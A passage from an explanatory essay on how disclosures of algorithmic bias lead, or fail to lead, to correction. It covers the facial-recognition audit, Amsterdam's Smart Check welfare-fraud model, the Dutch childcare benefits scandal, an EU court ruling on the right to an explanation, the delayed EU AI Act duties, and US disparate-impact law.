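All three named companies released new versions within about 190 days, with IBM taking 66. The new versions' error rates on darker-skinned women were 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points lower.

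Raji and Buolamwini conclude that the audit motivated these companies to act. The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because nobody had tested those two in 2017 and they may have been improving as well. IBM's and Microsoft's announcements of their updates are stronger evidence, because both referred to the study.

The circumstances were unusually favourable to correction. Making the programs fairer also made them more accurate overall, so the companies had a better product to sell. Their customers were software developers who could switch to a rival, and the study had named several rivals at once. A company that sells hiring software has less to gain from correcting bias, because employers seldom find out that the software has rejected good applicants.

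The companies also fixed only what the researchers had measured. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology later tested 189 programs, most of them for a different task, checking whether two photographs show the same person. False matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones, depending on the program. Even on the original task, IBM reported an error rate of 3.46 percent for darker-skinned women, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 16.97 percent. IBM had counted only the answers in which its program was at least 99 percent confident.

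To correct the bias, IBM built a more diverse collection of faces, but it used Flickr photographs without the consent of the people in them. In June 2020, after widespread protests over racial justice, IBM left the facial recognition market, and Amazon and Microsoft said they would temporarily stop selling the technology to police. Some critics objected to any police use of facial recognition, so a fairer program would not have satisfied them.

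### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair model

Amsterdam looked for bias before anyone outside the city had complained. Its caseworkers read each application for welfare benefits and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records and visit people's homes. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. In 2019, the city began designing Smart Check, a model that would choose whom to investigate. The city wanted to flag fewer people and be right more often.

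Amsterdam followed nearly all the usual advice when it built its welfare fraud model. It chose a model that people can read, trained it on about 3,400 past investigations and limited it to 15 features, such as assets and previous benefits. It left out sex, nationality and age. It consulted Deloitte and several public bodies, and when journalists asked for the code and documents, it promptly handed them over. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the results of the journalists' analysis.

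The first version was biased in the way many people had feared. These are its results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants.

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

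Non-Dutch applicants did worse on the first three measures and Dutch applicants on the fourth. Judging by the figures, the staff who checked the applications found that about 60 percent of the non-Dutch ones and 47 percent of the Dutch ones deserved investigation. Chouldechova's equation shows that when these rates differ, some conflict between the measures is unavoidable. The city chose the second row because it wanted to spread the burden of mistaken investigations evenly.

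It then reweighted the training data, making some past cases count for more than others. Suppose the data contain 100 people with Western nationalities, 40 of whom deserved investigation, and 100 with non-Western nationalities, 60 of whom did. If each of the 40 counts as 1.25 cases and each of the 60 as 0.83, both groups have a weighted total of about 50. The weights are reversed for the people who did not deserve investigation. Features that only reveal nationality then no longer help the model fit the training data.

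This worked on the test data, where people with Western and non-Western nationalities became about equally likely to be wrongly flagged. In 2023, the city tried the model on nearly 1,600 new applications, with real consequences. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch people than non-Dutch people, the reverse of the original bias, and women were 22 percent more likely to be wrongly flagged than men. It also flagged more people than the caseworkers had and was hardly any better at picking the right ones.

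Lighthouse Reports could explain the extra investigations but not the change in who was wrongly flagged. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, but caseworkers normally flagged about 7 percent of people, so the cutoff was probably too low for ordinary applicants.

Some of the change may have been chance. If half of the 1,600 applicants were men, and the model wrongly flagged 10 percent of the men and 12.2 percent of the women, z would be about 1.4, below the usual threshold of 1.96 for statistical significance. The project manager, Paul de Koning, wanted about another year of testing. He said the city could not "definitely" say that the model did not discriminate, which is a more cautious claim than saying that it did.

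In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the project. He later said it would have been hard to justify a pilot in which the algorithm "contained enormous bias", and that other parties would rightly have criticized him. He stopped because he expected to have to answer for the results, which is how deterrence is supposed to work. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

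### The bias that Amsterdam kept

To judge Smart Check, the city had also tested its caseworkers and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. When the city gave up the model, it went back to these caseworkers. By mid-2025 it had repeatedly postponed a promised report on human bias in the process. The city therefore exposed two biases and acted on one of them. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, told the reporters that returning to the old process was itself a decision, and that the process was biased too.

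The Participation Council, whose 15 members include benefit recipients and their advocates, was informed about the plan in 2021 and understood it, but could only give advice. Its objections led the city to drop some features, including age. In March 2022, the council called for an end to the experiment, arguing that the model was disproportionate when only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent, but the city went ahead.

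Journalists at Lighthouse Reports found a problem the city had missed. The model was more likely to wrongly flag parents, and reweighting had made this worse. The city later said it had not checked whether applicants had children. It could not legally give the journalists individual records, so it ran their tests itself and sent back the totals. The journalists had to trust those totals, but they could not have found the problem without the city's help.

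Smart Check's entry in the public Dutch Algorithm Register, titled *Researchworthiness*, lists the model as out of use but still includes favourable claims made before the pilot, such as that the model treats groups more equally than staff do on almost all sensitive characteristics. The entry was last changed in September 2025, and someone who relied on it would not learn that the pilot had failed. Ananny and Crawford describe this problem of outdated disclosure.

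### Exposure after six years of accusations

Amsterdam was careful partly because of an earlier national case, in which the Dutch government used an algorithm to create risk profiles of people who received childcare benefits. Amnesty International reported that the algorithm flagged non-Dutch nationals more often and adapted over time without meaningful human oversight.

The public learned about the algorithm in 2019. Over six years, the authorities had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. Families went into debt, and some lost their jobs or homes. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

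Few disclosures about an algorithm have had larger political consequences. Amsterdam's later caution suggests that this one helped prevent other harm, but it came too late for the families. The parents knew that officials had accused them, but no family could have told from its own case that the system was singling out foreigners. To protect them, someone with the authority to stop the system would have had to compare the accusations by nationality while it was running.

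### A right to an explanation, and five years without one

In these cases, correction depended on competition, an official's fear of criticism, and a national scandal. Correction would be more dependable with a duty to act on what a disclosure reveals, someone liable for failing to act, and a remedy for the people harmed. European law on automated decisions shows how much it matters when one of these three is missing.

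A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment had found her credit insufficient. When she tried to find out why, the data protection authority ordered the credit agency, now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria, to give her meaningful information about the logic of the decision. The agency appealed, claiming a trade secret (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, 2025).

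In October 2019, an Austrian court found that the agency had violated CK's rights by telling her little more than that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The ruling was final and enforceable, but the agency told her nothing more. The Vienna city authorities, who had to enforce the ruling, decided that the agency had already done enough. CK had to go to court again, and the second court asked the EU's highest court what the agency had to tell her.

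The EU court ruled in February 2025 that a company must describe the procedure it actually applied so that the person affected can understand which of their data it used and how, according to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). The company could, for example, say how different data would have changed the result. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because that is neither concise nor intelligible. If a company claims a trade secret, it must show the disputed information to a regulator or a court, which weighs the competing interests. A country may not make a general rule, as Austria had, that trade secrets come first.

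The ruling deals sensibly with secrecy, and the proposal to give different information to different audiences works in much the same way. The ruling is less useful against bias. CK has a right to an explanation of her own score, but like other individual explanations, it need not reveal how the agency scores women or immigrants in general. An expert appointed by the Vienna court had suggested giving her a list of scores the agency had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The expert wanted her to be able to check that the explanation was accurate, but such a list could also reveal a pattern in how the agency scores different groups if it included people's sex or address.

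The case mainly shows that even a clear right can be hard to enforce. CK had a final judgment in her favour, but more than five years later the courts were still working out what the company had to tell her.

### Duties that start later

The EU's AI Act goes further by requiring companies to look for bias themselves. Providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit, must examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination and take steps to prevent and reduce them. A provider with reason to think its system breaks the Act's rules must immediately correct, disable or withdraw it.

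These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them shortly before that date. The delay covers AI used in employment and credit assessment, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties will now apply to such systems from December 2, 2027, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*. In late 2026, a European employer that finds a bias in its hiring software therefore has no duty under these provisions to fix it, though it must still obey the EU's older anti-discrimination laws.

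The amendment may make bias easier to find in the meantime. Auditors often lack records of people's race or sex, partly because of data protection law. The amendment extends the legal basis for processing some personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

Colorado legislators passed a law in 2024 that would require companies to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, but they postponed it in 2025, before any company had to comply.

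### Who can be liable in the United States

American law can already require an employer to justify a disparity. In a disparate-impact case under Title VII, the rejected applicants must first show that a practice has unequal effects, but they do not have to prove that the employer meant to discriminate. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and that the business needs it. Even if the employer succeeds, the applicants can win by identifying an equally good practice with less unequal effects that the employer refused to adopt.

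*A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (Burrows, 2026) describes a case that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) settled in 2021. A trucking company had rejected women as drivers because of a test, but had no evidence that the test measured anything the job required. Many of the women had already done the work successfully. The test was not AI, but the same question would apply to the dispatcher tool, which may not be measuring anything the job requires when it gives weight to career gaps.

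Burrows, who chaired the EEOC at the time, is defending a policy that the federal government has since abandoned. President Trump ordered federal agencies in April 2025 to give such cases low priority, and the Justice Department issued an opinion against the EEOC's guidelines in June 2026. Burrows argues that the law protects every group equally and forbids only unjustified differences, in reply to the charge that the guidelines push employers to favour some groups.

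Burrows is right about what the law forbids, but the department's concern about incentives has some basis. An employer with a ratio of 0.67 could spend months finding out whether career gaps predict poor work, or it could quietly adjust its selections until the ratio reached 0.8, which might well be cheaper. Better evidence about which features predict good work would reduce the temptation to adjust selections, but ending enforcement also removes a reason to collect that evidence.

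Rejected applicants can still sue an employer under Title VII, and they may also be able to sue the vendor. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a man rejected for more than 100 jobs sued the company whose software the employers used to process applications. In July 2024, a federal court in California allowed claims that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent, and in May 2025 it let the age-discrimination claims proceed on behalf of other applicants over 40. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates. But if vendors can be liable, they have a reason to correct biased models, and they are best able to do so when more than a hundred employers share one vendor's model.

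States can act too. California regulators have made clear that existing discrimination law applies fully to automated hiring, so employers remain responsible for what their software does, according to PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026).

### One ratio under five rules

The difference in selection rates between men and women who applied to be dispatchers has a z-score of 2.12, so it counts as adverse impact under the usual test. The rule that applies determines what the company has to do about it.

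| Rule | What the company must do about the 0.67 | Who has to act first |
|---|---|---|
| New York City's hiring law | Publish it | The company, every year |
| Title VII, enforced by federal agencies | Probably nothing, unless there is evidence of intent | An agency that now gives these cases low priority |
| Title VII, enforced by a private lawsuit | Justify the penalty for career gaps, or risk having to change the tool and pay lost wages | A rejected applicant |
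| EU right to an explanation | Nothing, but it must explain an applicant's own score if she asks | A rejected applicant |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Look for the cause and reduce any bias likely to lead to unlawful discrimination | The company, under a regulator's supervision |

The rules can reinforce one another. A woman in New York may have no reason to suspect that the tool disadvantages women until she reads the published ratio. She could then use the ratio as a starting point for a Title VII lawsuit, in which the company would have to defend its penalty for career gaps. Publishing the ratio would not by itself force the company to do so.
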